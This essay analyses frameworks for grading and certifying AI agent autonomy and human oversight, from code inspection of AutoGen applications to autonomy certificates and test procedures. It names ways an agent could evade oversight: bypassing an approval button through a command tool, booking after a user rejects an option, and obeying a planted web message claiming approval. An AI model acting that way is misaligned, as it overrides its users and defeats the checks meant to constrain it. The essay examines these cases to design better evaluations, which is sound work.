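This scheme grades actions and environment separately, so a sandboxed coding agent doesn't have to be classed as fully autonomous or not. The agent gets the highest grade for actions because it can run any code, and a lower grade for environment because of the sandbox. The environment grade also depends on the kind of sandbox. Docker containers, a common way to isolate a program, stop an agent from directly altering the computer they run on. But AutoGen's default containers allow internet access, so they get the middle grade. The lowest grade requires the developer to restrict internet access, memory and computing power as well.

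Raters can determine many of the grades from particular settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three grades for human involvement. Another setting caps the number of replies or rounds of conversation. If the developer hasn't set a cap, the application gets the highest grade for orchestration. It also gets the highest grade for actions unless the developer has explicitly switched off code execution, so an application can get high grades because of settings its developer never thought about.

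Three researchers used this scheme to score ten applications and agreed on a final grade for each attribute. Five were the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen, measured by GitHub stars, and the researchers chose the other five for their significance. Eight of the ten got the highest grade for actions, and none got the lowest. Cihon and colleagues suggest this is because developers usually want agents to do more than chat. Seven got the highest grade for environment, and seven for human involvement.

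All ten applications had logs. That may be because they were open-source projects, whose developers care about transparency. Cihon and colleagues note that a closed product might keep logs for its developers without showing them to users.

Composio, a platform on which people build their own agents, has an unusual combination of grades. It has the lowest grades for orchestration and observability because its agents interact in a predetermined order and users can see what they are doing. It has the highest grade for the other three attributes because it can run any code, does so outside a protected environment and never consults the user. Someone who looked only at the order in which its agents interact would think it tightly controlled. Cihon and colleagues don't combine the five grades into one level, and doing so for Composio would hide the reasons for concern.

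### Agreement between the raters

Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, to measure how well the three raters agreed. The formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the proportion of pairs of ratings that match and Pₑ is the proportion that would match by chance. If 80% of pairs match and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

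The overall figure was 0.64, just above the threshold of about 0.6 that researchers conventionally use for "substantial" agreement. The attributes varied a lot:

- Orchestration: 0.67
- Human in the loop: 0.65
- Environment: 0.60
- Observability: 0.47
- Actions: 0.30

Actions were hard to score because developers add their own tools and other frameworks to AutoGen, and the standard settings don't show what these can do. A rater has to find each tool, read its code and work out whether it allows a few specific actions or practically anything. Environment was similarly hard to score because an agent in a restricted container may get wider access by calling another system. For observability, the raters had trouble deciding whether logs that help a developer fix bugs also help a user follow what is going on.

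The low kappa for actions may overstate how often the raters disagreed. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, which are more common when most applications get the same grade. If the raters' individual grades were distributed like the final ones, with eight applications in the highest grade for actions and two in the middle, the raters would match by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For orchestration, where the applications split two, five and three, they would match by chance 38% of the time. On these assumptions, kappas of 0.30 and 0.67 imply that about 78% of pairs of grades matched for actions and about 80% for orchestration. Observability would have the lowest proportion of matches, at about 74%.

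This estimate is rough because the final grades may differ from the raters' initial ones, and with only ten applications, one disputed case noticeably changes it. A kappa of 0.30 is still poor. If nearly every application can run code, the measure is useful only if raters can use it to identify the exceptions, and they couldn't do so reliably.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades are right, either. Two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that requires a human and others that run without one. The scoring rules give such mixtures the middle grade for human involvement, but in the final results Dream Team has the highest autonomy grade for that attribute and GraphRAG has the lowest. Cihon and colleagues mention that the human may be a fallback or the main source of input. That might explain the difference, but the setting for human input doesn't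 record which role the human has.

They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They answer that it may depend on which kinds of action require approval. To judge that, a rater would have to know what each action does, the question the raters found hardest.

### What inspection misses, and why it may be worth doing

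Even a setting that looks clear may not describe what happens when the agent runs. An AutoGen agent with human input set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay without human input. An agent that talks to the user may also be running many sub-agents that never consult anyone. In both cases the code includes a human in the loop, but that person may have little influence on the work.

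Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting the code can't reveal how an agent adapts to user input, how it behaves in a complicated environment, or how its actions change the conditions it works in. A lost network connection might prevent it from doing things the code allows. Users' competence matters too, because asking for approval is a weak safeguard if the person asked doesn't understand the question.

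Platforms such as AutoGen Studio and Composio are particularly hard to grade because people use them to build applications with different degrees of autonomy. One customer might run code inside a container and another outside it, so a single grade for the platform's environment can't be right for both, even if the raters have read its source code carefully.

The argument for inspecting code is that it is cheap, safe and easy to repeat. An evaluator who runs an agent has to prepare an environment and tasks, pay for computing and risk the agent doing damage. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose has these drawbacks because it requires repeated runs with different amounts of help from a user. Reading code avoids them, and a developer can do it before an agent is finished, when a risky setting is still easy to change. Cihon and colleagues hope eventually to cover all open-source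 applications of AutoGen, using AI to help with the grading. They present inspection as a complement to tests of running systems, with results that can be compared with those tests.

The method reduces cost and risk because it doesn't run the agent. The pilot provides less support for the claim about scale. Three researchers graded ten applications built on one framework, and they agreed least on actions, the attribute that determines whether an agent can do practically anything. An AI grader would have to interpret the same custom tools more consistently than they did. A survey also can't include proprietary agents unless their developers provide the code.

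A large survey could still reveal much about defaults, which are easy to read and affect many applications at once. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight arrangements, though Composio consistently overrode the default of running code inside a container. Framework maintainers can therefore influence the autonomy of many agents through the defaults they choose.

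Inspection also helps reviewers prepare for a test. If a reviewer reads an unfamiliar agent's code and finds that it can run any command on the host computer, they can put the agent in a container before first running it.

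## Levels given to the AI system as a whole

A level based on code covers one program. People also give levels to a whole AI system, such as ChatGPT, regardless of where it runs or who uses it. These levels make it easy to compare this year's systems with last year's. But a single level can't describe every use of a system that one office may use to check spelling and another may leave to work unsupervised overnight.

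### Two scales from Google DeepMind

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out two scales, first published in 2023 and revised in September 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company.

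The first scale rates capability by combining performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A narrow system does one task or a clearly limited set, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level |
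|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

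The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Among general systems, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar models available in September 2023 at Level 1, or "Emerging AGI". Those models wrote short essays and simple code competently, but did worse at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right.

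The second scale has six autonomy levels, which describe how people and AI work together. The last column of the table below shows the capability that Morris and colleagues think is likely to make each level workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing |
| 1: AI as a tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts of it | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
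| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when the human calls on it | Having a model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
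| 5: AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A system has an autonomy level only in a particular use, although that last column makes the level easy to mistake for a second capability rating. The examples are activities, and one system can take part in several of them. The chess program Stockfish has the same superhuman performance level in every use, but its autonomy level varies. Somebody who trains with it, working through positions together, uses it at Autonomy Level 3. A journalist who uses it to check a single move for an article uses it at Level 1.

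### What capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues write that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". By "unlock" they mean that people could possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt the paradigm successfully. For example, they consider AI as a collaborator possible with Emerging AGI and likely with Competent AGI. Designers and users then choose among the unlocked levels, and may have good reasons to choose a low one.

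They illustrate this with cars. Even when cars that can drive themselves anywhere are widely available, learners will need cars with no automation to practise in, and examiners will need them for driving tests. Some people will drive for pleasure, and drivers may have to take over in weather in which the sensors fail. Similarly, a company might build an AGI and never let it run autonomously, or give it more autonomy in some circumstances than in others.

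Capability sets a rough upper limit on autonomy, but the limit varies from task to task. Morris and colleagues expect general systems to be uneven, with an Emerging AGI reaching Level 2 or even Level 3 performance on some tasks. This is why their table lists Expert as the level needed for a narrow system to act as a consultant, but only Emerging for a general one, which may already be good enough at the few tasks that matter to its user. An overall capability rating is therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy is feasible for a particular job, since the job may depend on the system's strengths or its weaknesses.

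The limit also depends on abilities that a test of finished work might miss. Morris and colleagues suggest that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI can recognize when to ask a human for help and can model what its users think. If two systems write equally good reports but only one asks for help at the right moments, it would be reasonable to give that one more freedom.

### The autonomous assistant in 2026

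Morris and colleagues give only one example of Autonomy Level 5, the autonomous personal assistant, and mark it "not yet unlocked". The 2025 revision renamed the "Virtuoso" performance level "Exceptional", but its ratings still describe systems as of September 2023.

The entry now looks dated in one respect, because a user can turn off a coding agent's approval requests and leave it to work alone. If full autonomy meant only that nobody has to intervene, people would already have unlocked it for some programming jobs.

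Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 AI can act as people intend without continuous oversight, and that it consults them when it should. A user who leaves an agent unattended has shown trust in it, but that trust may be misplaced. To show that somebody had unlocked Level 5, we would need evidence of what agents do when nobody is watching and whether they stop to ask when they should, not just of how long they run.

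In 2026, Lassiter and Bent still described fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, although Feng and colleagues had placed two research systems at Level 5 of their own scale a year earlier. The two claims are compatible because the top levels are defined differently. An agent that never consults anybody fits Feng's Level 5, but it doesn't meet the standard that Morris and colleagues set, because it can't ask for help when it needs to.

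The forecast in their table may also have been too cautious for some kinds of work. They thought full autonomy would probably need Exceptional AGI, which performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. But general systems are better at some tasks than others, so a coding agent could be ready to do routine software repairs alone long before it reached that standard in other work. A personal assistant that handles somebody's money, medical appointments and family quarrels can go wrong in far more ways, so success in programming is weak evidence that such an assistant could work alone.

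### A grade for the share of tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do give an autonomy grade to the system itself. They define autonomy as a capacity, as Lassiter and Bent do, and adapt their grades from the driving standard. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually one or more people. There are six grades, although Lassiter and Bent leave out the lowest when they reproduce the scale:

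- A.0, no autonomy: the system depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can do a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees the others.
- A.2, partial: it can do a range of automated tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate: it can do the majority of tasks independently, but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
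- A.4, high: it can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- A.5, full: it can do all tasks without oversight or control.

The grades depend on the share of all tasks that the system does independently. For a car, the full set of tasks is fairly clear because driving consists of known jobs. A general-purpose agent can attempt almost anything a user types, so "the majority of tasks" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which tasks to count.

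Suppose an office agent sorts email, books meetings and files receipts by itself, but needs a person's help to draft contracts and pay suppliers. It does three of the five kinds of task by itself, which is a majority and suggests A.3. If the rater adds hiring staff and negotiating the rent to the list, and the agent can do neither alone, the same agent does three of seven, or 43%, which suggests A.2.

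Counting individual jobs gives a different result. In one week the agent might handle 180 emails, 12 meetings and 8 receipts alone, and need help with 2 contracts and 3 payments. That is 200 of 205 jobs done independently, or about 98%. The figure is high because email is common, and it gives the owner no information about the five jobs that could cost the most money.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade for AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has the same problem. They give it an A.3. It chooses its moves without oversight, but people have to start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure the program follows tournament rules. The A.3 makes sense only if running the event is part of AlphaGo's work. If the list contained only choosing moves, AlphaGo would do everything on it and deserve a higher grade.

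A.4 also depends on the rater's choices. "Certain circumstances" could be as broad as a whole city or as narrow as one spreadsheet, and almost any working agent can do all the tasks if the circumstances are narrow enough. A grade of A.4 is therefore informative only alongside a description of those circumstances, as is the level of a driving feature.

A rater could solve the problem by counting only the tasks that one company gives the agent. This produces a usable grade, but it applies only to the agent in that company, and another company would need its own. Alternatively, researchers could agree on a standard list of tasks for all general-purpose systems. The grade would then apply to the system itself, but the list might not resemble any customer's work, and adding new tasks to it could suddenly lower a system's grade.

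Morris and colleagues face the same difficulty with generality and acknowledge that they haven't resolved it. They don't propose a benchmark, but ask which tasks one should include, what proportion of them a system must master and whether some should be compulsory. They want a "living" benchmark that testers can add tasks to. It is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

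### Whether the grades measure ability

Lassiter and Bent cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades as an example of autonomy evaluations that rely on capability benchmarks. This is only partly right, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use no benchmark to determine autonomy. They say the field has no standard way to measure it, and they suggest measures only for other properties. For example, they propose judging the complexity of an agent's goals partly by the length of the tasks it can complete.

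They also don't count tasks when they grade real systems. They give ChatGPT-3.5 an A.2 because people have to start its tasks and check its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools an A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. These are reasonable judgements about how much help each system needs, but another rater couldn't reproduce them by adding up tasks.

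However, the wording does bring in ability, because every grade from A.1 upwards begins with what the system "can" do or is able to do. Most grades then add what the principal has to do, and the two parts may conflict. For example, a bank might have an agent that could process nearly every loan application alone, but require an employee to watch it continuously and be ready to stop it. The agent's ability suggests at least A.3, while the employee's job matches A.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say which part takes precedence.

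This also complicates one of the uses they propose for the grades, deciding how much oversight a system needs. They suggest periodic review for A.1 and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, for A.4. But suppose a rater has already lowered the bank's agent to A.2 because an employee watches it. If a regulator then relaxed the rules because of the low grade, the regulator would be removing the supervision that justified it. Regulators could avoid this by grading ability first and recording supervision separately.

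### Summarising an uneven system

Any level for a whole system has to summarize many strengths and weaknesses. Morris and colleagues base it on the standard a system reaches on most tasks. Suppose a system is Expert at seven of ten tasks, Competent at two and Emerging at one. It is Expert overall if "most" means 70%, but Competent if "most" means 90%, because it is at least Competent on nine tasks. They decline to name a figure, but expect the right proportion to be very high and below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

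*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) classifies research agents by their proficiency in forming hypotheses, running experiments and reasoning. At Level 0, scientists use machine-learning models as tools. A Level 1 agent is a research assistant that does tasks scientists have defined, a Level 2 agent is a collaborator that helps refine hypotheses, and a Level 3 agent is a scientist that develops ideas beyond existing research. The paper calls these levels of autonomy but assigns them by what an agent can do. When Gao and colleagues wrote it, they knew of several Level 1 agents and none at Level 2 or 3.

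To reach a level, an agent must have that level's abilities in all three areas, so its weakest area determines its level. The first agent in this table is Gao and colleagues' example, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Agent | Hypothesis | Experiment | Reasoning | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The rule avoids overstating an agent's abilities. A scientist who uses a Level 2 agent can rely on at least Level 2 work in every area, which an average wouldn't guarantee. The third agent averages 2.3, but its reasoning would fall short for anyone expecting a collaborator.

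The rule works less well for measuring progress and danger. If the first agent's hypotheses improved to Level 3, its overall level would stay at 2 because its reasoning hadn't improved. The third agent would jump from Level 1 to Level 3 after an improvement in reasoning alone. Even at Level 1, the lowest level of the three, it might be the most dangerous, since it could devise new laboratory methods without the judgement to interpret the results. Gao and colleagues worry that people could use research agents to identify hazardous substances, and Morris and colleagues warn about systems that become good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Somebody looking for hazards needs to know a system's strongest dangerous ability, which a level based on its weakest area doesn't show.

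The alternative is to keep the ratings separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of a system has four grades, for autonomy, efficacy (its ability to affect its environment), goal complexity (how complicated its goals can be), and generality (the range of its tasks).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
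| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a web browser. Their efficacy grades differ, because those depend on how much a system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. A system that can make only minor changes gets E.1 in a simulation and E.3 in the physical world. A system that can make substantial changes, but only through people, also gets E.3.

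### Eight axes for each version

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), short for "intelligent systems", divides the description further, into eight dimensions. A rater gives the system a level from 0 to 5 on each dimension and plots the levels on a radar chart, with about 1.7 million (6⁸) possible combinations. Porter and colleagues developed the framework partly from 25 projects in fields such as health care, mining and shipping. They too define autonomy as a capacity.

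They object that a single level hides too much. A Level 3 car has a human ready to take over, while on one maritime scale a Level 3 ship does not. Carmakers have invented labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for systems that don't fit neatly into one level. A developer can also use a low number to suggest that a system is safe, even if its surroundings change too quickly for its operator to follow. The four-grade profile still merges freedom from human intervention with freedom from human monitoring, which Porter and colleagues treat separately.

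A company's email agent shows why that separation is useful. In the first version below, the agent drafts replies and a clerk corrects and sends them. In the second, the agent sends its own replies while the clerk watches on a screen. In the third, the clerk reads only a sample of the replies each evening. The numbers are illustrative.

| Dimension | Clerk sends | Clerk watches | Clerk samples |
|---|---|---|---|
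| Underspecification: works without explicit rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness: copes with uncertainty and change | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth: does different types of task | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Depth: does complex, many-layered tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Environmental diversity: works in varied surroundings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Environmental dynamism: works in fast-changing surroundings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independence from intervention | 1 | 4 | 4 |
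| Independence from oversight | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Underspecification is at Level 4 because the agent's model learned mostly from unlabelled text, and adaptiveness is at Level 2 because the agent has a few fixed responses to known problems, such as an unreadable attachment. These ratings and the next four are the same for every version, since the company hasn't changed the model, the tools or the work. Letting the agent send its own replies raises one rating, and ending constant monitoring raises another. Under a weakest-area rule, the first two versions would both be at Level 1, so the company's decision to stop checking replies before they go out wouldn't change the overall level.

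This level of detail means the patterns can't be ranked. An agent that scores higher than another on depth but lower on oversight is neither above nor below it overall, so a regulator who wants a single threshold has to decide which axes matter. Porter and colleagues leave that choice to users.

The shape on the chart is presented as an immediate visual summary of a system's overall capability, but it can also mislead because its area depends partly on the order of the axes. With eight evenly spaced axes, the area is ½ sin 45° × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₈r₁), where each r is the level on one axis. A system with Level 5 on the first four axes and 0 on the rest covers an area of about 26.5. A system with Level 5 on every second axis and 0 on the others has just as many high ratings, but its area is zero because each high level is next to a 0. Comparing systems one axis at a time is therefore more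 reliable than comparing the sizes of their shapes.

### What a system-wide level can predict

A level for the whole system is most useful before many people have deployed the system. If a new system reaches the Expert level across most tasks, governments can start to prepare for lost jobs without waiting to see what each employer does. Morris and colleagues associate that level with economic disruption, but also with fewer botched tasks. They expect the most extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. Capability is the right basis for these forecasts of what could happen somewhere, because a developer can release one model to millions of users who will each set it up differently.

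A system's capability level is a weak guide to any one installation. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as an Expert system because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users find it too hard to write the prompts that bring out its best work. A deployed system can also be riskier than its level suggests if somebody gives it a company's passwords. The level doesn't account for the user's skill or the passwords because neither is a property of the system.

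Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that their profiles don't last. An agent's grades can change while its underlying model stays the same, if it gains new tools, memory or better reasoning, or is placed in a service with hundreds of millions of users. They ask at what point one agent becomes a different agent, and see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. In their own table they already grade "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use)", so the same model without tools would need a separate row.

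## Levels given to one deployment, and autonomy certificates

A single deployment is the narrowest unit proposed for an autonomy level. A company might run an agent with a database tool on its test servers and the same agent without that tool on its public website, and each deployment would have its own level. These levels can account for passwords, permissions and approval settings, but somebody has to assign many more of them.

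### A maximum level for one configuration

Feng and colleagues propose recording these levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent may operate, for one set of technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. A third party issues the certificate to the developer. It then stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it before working with the agent.

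The certified level is a maximum. An agent with a Level 3 certificate may leave more of the planning to its user than Level 3 requires, but it must not behave like a Level 4 agent, which contacts the user only about obstacles and approvals. Readers of the certificate therefore know the minimum involvement a user can count on.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators decide what to examine. For an agent at Level 4 or 5, evaluators would focus on the parts responsible for long-term planning. For an agent at Level 2 or 3, they would focus more on the parts that control when and how it asks the user for feedback. Certificates could also help agents from different developers work together. For example, if a travel company's booking agent calls an airline's agent, the company could find out in advance whether the airline's agent will need answers to questions along the way.

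### From autonomy case to certificate

A developer can't get a certificate just by declaring a level. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer prepares an autonomy case, which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The developer submits the case together with a working agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The third party runs its own private evaluations to check that the agent meets the objectives in the case.
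4. If the agent meets them, the third party issues a certificate for the level in the case. If it doesn't, the third party informs the developer and requests a new version of the agent, the case or both.

The third party could be a company, a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Feng and colleagues' closest analogy is Cloudflare, an internet company that offers encryption certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. Software can check a website's configuration, but checking whether an agent consults its user often enough takes many runs and some judgement.

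Autonomy cases are modelled on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given context. Both contain objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments and a description of the scope. Suppose a developer wants a Level 3 certificate for a travel agent. One objective might be that the agent always discusses the itinerary with the user before booking anything. The developer could argue that the code blocks the booking tool until the user has commented on the plan, and offer the code and the logs of 500 test bookings as evidence. The scope would be one model, one set of prompts and tools, and one booking site.

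A developer can also use an autonomy case as part of a safety case. Feng and colleagues suggest arguing that a Level 3 agent is safe in some high-stakes contexts because it will ask its user for advice before acting. That argument holds only if the user will notice what is wrong with the agent's proposal, and an autonomy case contains no evidence about that.

### Thirty-six certificates for one product

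A certificate becomes invalid when the agent's technical specifications or environment change, because either change can alter how the agent interacts with its user. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might create new tasks to divide between the agent and its user. To renew the certificate, the developer repeats the whole procedure with the updated agent and an updated case.

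Suppose a company sells a support agent with a choice of three models and four tool sets, and its customers use it on a website, in an office chat program and in a phone app. Each of the 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 configurations needs its own certificate, even if all 36 have the same level. Small changes then affect many certificates.

| What changes | Certificates to renew |
|---|---|
| One of the models | 12 (4 tool sets × 3 environments) |
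| One of the tool sets | 9 (3 models × 3 environments) |
| One of the environments | 12 (3 models × 4 tool sets) |
| A prompt that every configuration uses | 36 |

If the company updated each model once a quarter, model updates alone would require 144 renewals a year.

Feng and colleagues reply that the third party could review minor updates faster if it had approved an earlier version of the case. This would work for an update that adds a currency conversion tool. It would work less well for changes to prompts and models, because a small edit can have a large effect on the user. Deleting "ask before sending" from a prompt could raise the agent's level, and switching models, which can alter how often the agent consults its user, may take only one changed line of configuration. Somebody has to test the agent again to find out whether such an update is minor, and that testing is most of the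 work the faster review was supposed to save.

A more promising way to reduce the number is to group configurations that enforce the ceiling with the same code. If the orchestration code holds every outgoing email until a person clicks a button, no model can send one through that code without the click. One examination of the button could then cover all three models and reduce the 36 reviews to 12. The reviewer would still have to look at each tool set, since a tool that runs arbitrary commands might let the agent bypass the button. Grouping doesn't help with an agent that decides when to consult the user, because its ceiling depends on the model.

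Another approach is to enforce limits while the agent runs. *A2AS* (2025) describes a security framework with "behavior certificates", which list what an agent may do. An engineer might allow it to read certain files, write none and run only approved commands. Separate software applies these restrictions, so they can stay in place when the model changes. But they don't determine when the agent has to consult its user. An organisation can also sign its own certificate, so outsiders have to trust the organisation.

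Autonomy certificates also need rules for the time between a change and a renewal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies this gap in a different design, in which auditors certify an agent's capabilities and a platform compares the certificate with live data. The design has no formal protocol for re-certification, emergency revocation or a grace period. Without such rules, the support company would have to switch off 12 configurations or run them without valid certificates if a supplier withdrew a model and the review of its replacement took two weeks.

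### Finding the least help an agent needs

A developer has to know which level to claim before applying for a certificate. To determine the level, Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which an agent works on test tasks while a user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by to help. They consider code inspection a useful preliminary check, but it doesn't show how the user and the agent interact.

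The tester chooses the tasks and a required success rate, T, and then follows this algorithm:

1. Run the agent without any help. If it reaches T, it is Level 5.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who gives approvals and refusals, as at Level 4.
3. If it still falls short, add the kinds of help that users give at Level 3, then Level 2, then Level 1, in one round after another. Record the help in each round.
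4. Stop at the first round in which the agent reaches T. Compare the record with the descriptions of the five levels to determine the agent's level.

The table shows invented results for an office agent with 100 tasks and a T of 80%.

| Round | Help available | Tasks completed | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 52 | No |
| 2 | Approvals and refusals | 66 | No |
| 3 | Feedback and preferences as well | 83 | Yes |

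The agent is Level 3, but the level depends heavily on T, for which Feng and colleagues don't propose a value. The same results would make the agent Level 5 with a T of 50% and Level 4 with a T of 65%. With a T of 90%, the tester would have to continue to a fourth round. The result is also uncertain because the agent was tested on only 100 tasks. The 95% margin of error on a score of 83% is about seven percentage points, so the agent's true success rate in that round could be below 80%.

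If testing starts with no help, an agent needs five rounds to be classed as Level 1. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then reducing the help if the agent succeeds and increasing it if the agent fails. A tester who guessed Level 3 for the office agent would need two rounds instead of three, one to see it pass with feedback and one to see it fail with approvals alone.

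This shortcut assumes that more help never makes the results worse, but Feng and colleagues justify some Level 5 agents on the grounds that a user's help would make them worse. Suppose another agent completes 82% of its tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 81% with feedback. A tester who began with no help would see it pass, stop and class it as Level 5, while one who began with approvals, at Level 4, would see it fail, then see it pass with feedback and class it as Level 3.

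The level also depends on the helper's skill. An accountant might get a tax agent to T with one comment, while a trainee might have to try several kinds of help. A level from an assisted evaluation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, the value of T and who was helping.

### Why the test doesn't establish a ceiling

An assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while a certificate limits how independently it may behave. Suppose a developer sells a Level 1 coding agent, which leaves the planning to the programmer and asks before every step. Nobody answers questions in the first round of the test, so the tester has to switch off the agent's questions to find out what it can do alone. If it then completes 90% of the tasks, it scores Level 5. But the version on sale never works alone, so a Level 1 certificate would describe it correctly. If the tester left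 the questions on, the agent would stop at the first one and fail the round only because of that setting. Feng and colleagues don't specify which version to test.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent that never asks its user anything and gets half its work wrong would miss T in the first round, so the tester would keep adding help until the results were good enough. If that took a collaborator who edited the plan and took over some of the work, the agent would be rated Level 2. But the version on sale would still work alone and make the same mistakes. A third party that issued a Level 2 certificate based on this test would be assuring customers that they could take over, when the product might give them no way to do so.

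Feng and colleagues write that an autonomy evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure finds the minimum it needs. The two amounts differ when an overcautious agent asks for more help than it needs or a reckless one asks for less.

The test still helps a developer choose a design. If an agent succeeds only with feedback, the developer has a good reason not to sell it as a Level 4 or 5 product. The test is less suitable for Feng and colleagues' other purpose, which is to let a third party verify a developer's claim about the level at which an agent operates.

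### Separate levels for ability and permission

One way to avoid this confusion is to give a deployment two levels. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, do this at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their capability levels, C1 to C5, describe what an agent can do, and their allowed levels, A1 to A5, describe what the company lets it do. Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the allowed level. They then choose the allowed level based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who will be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the agent until it is redesigned.

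One of the company's systems looks for gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and starts jobs to fill them. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break a broad goal into steps and coordinate several agents, each of which would be only C3 on its own. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen job could corrupt data that other systems use. The company could also run it at A2, where it would only make recommendations, and would not need to reassess its capability to do so.

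Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, so it advises and people decide. A bad decision about equipment is hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues consider the two cases evidence that their framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that a company can use two levels in practice, but they include no figures for errors or accidents, so they can't show that the lower allowed levels prevented any harm.

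An assisted evaluation could contribute to the capability rating in a scheme like this. The certificate would correspond to the allowed level, and would need different evidence.

### What a test of the ceiling would observe

To test a ceiling, an evaluator would run the agent exactly as customers will receive it and check whether it ever acts more independently than its level permits. The agent's success rate wouldn't matter, so an agent that asks for permission, gets no reply and leaves the job unfinished has stayed within the ceiling.

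For a Level 3 travel agent, the evaluator might create situations in which it would be convenient to stop consulting the user:

- The user doesn't answer a question about the itinerary, and the evaluator checks whether the agent books it anyway.
- The user rejects a hotel, and the evaluator checks whether the agent books it through another site.
- The user writes "do whatever you think best" in the original request, which might lead the agent to stop asking for preferences.
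- A web page contains a false message that the user has already approved the booking.

The evaluator would also need a record of each run showing what the agent did and what the user had agreed to by then. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends similar evidence for agents that use a person's online accounts. Certifiers should check whether an agent stays within authorised limits and leaves a record people can review, as well as whether it completes its task. The standard should become stricter when an agent moves from processing information to taking action, and stricter again when the action is irreversible or could cost a lot of money.

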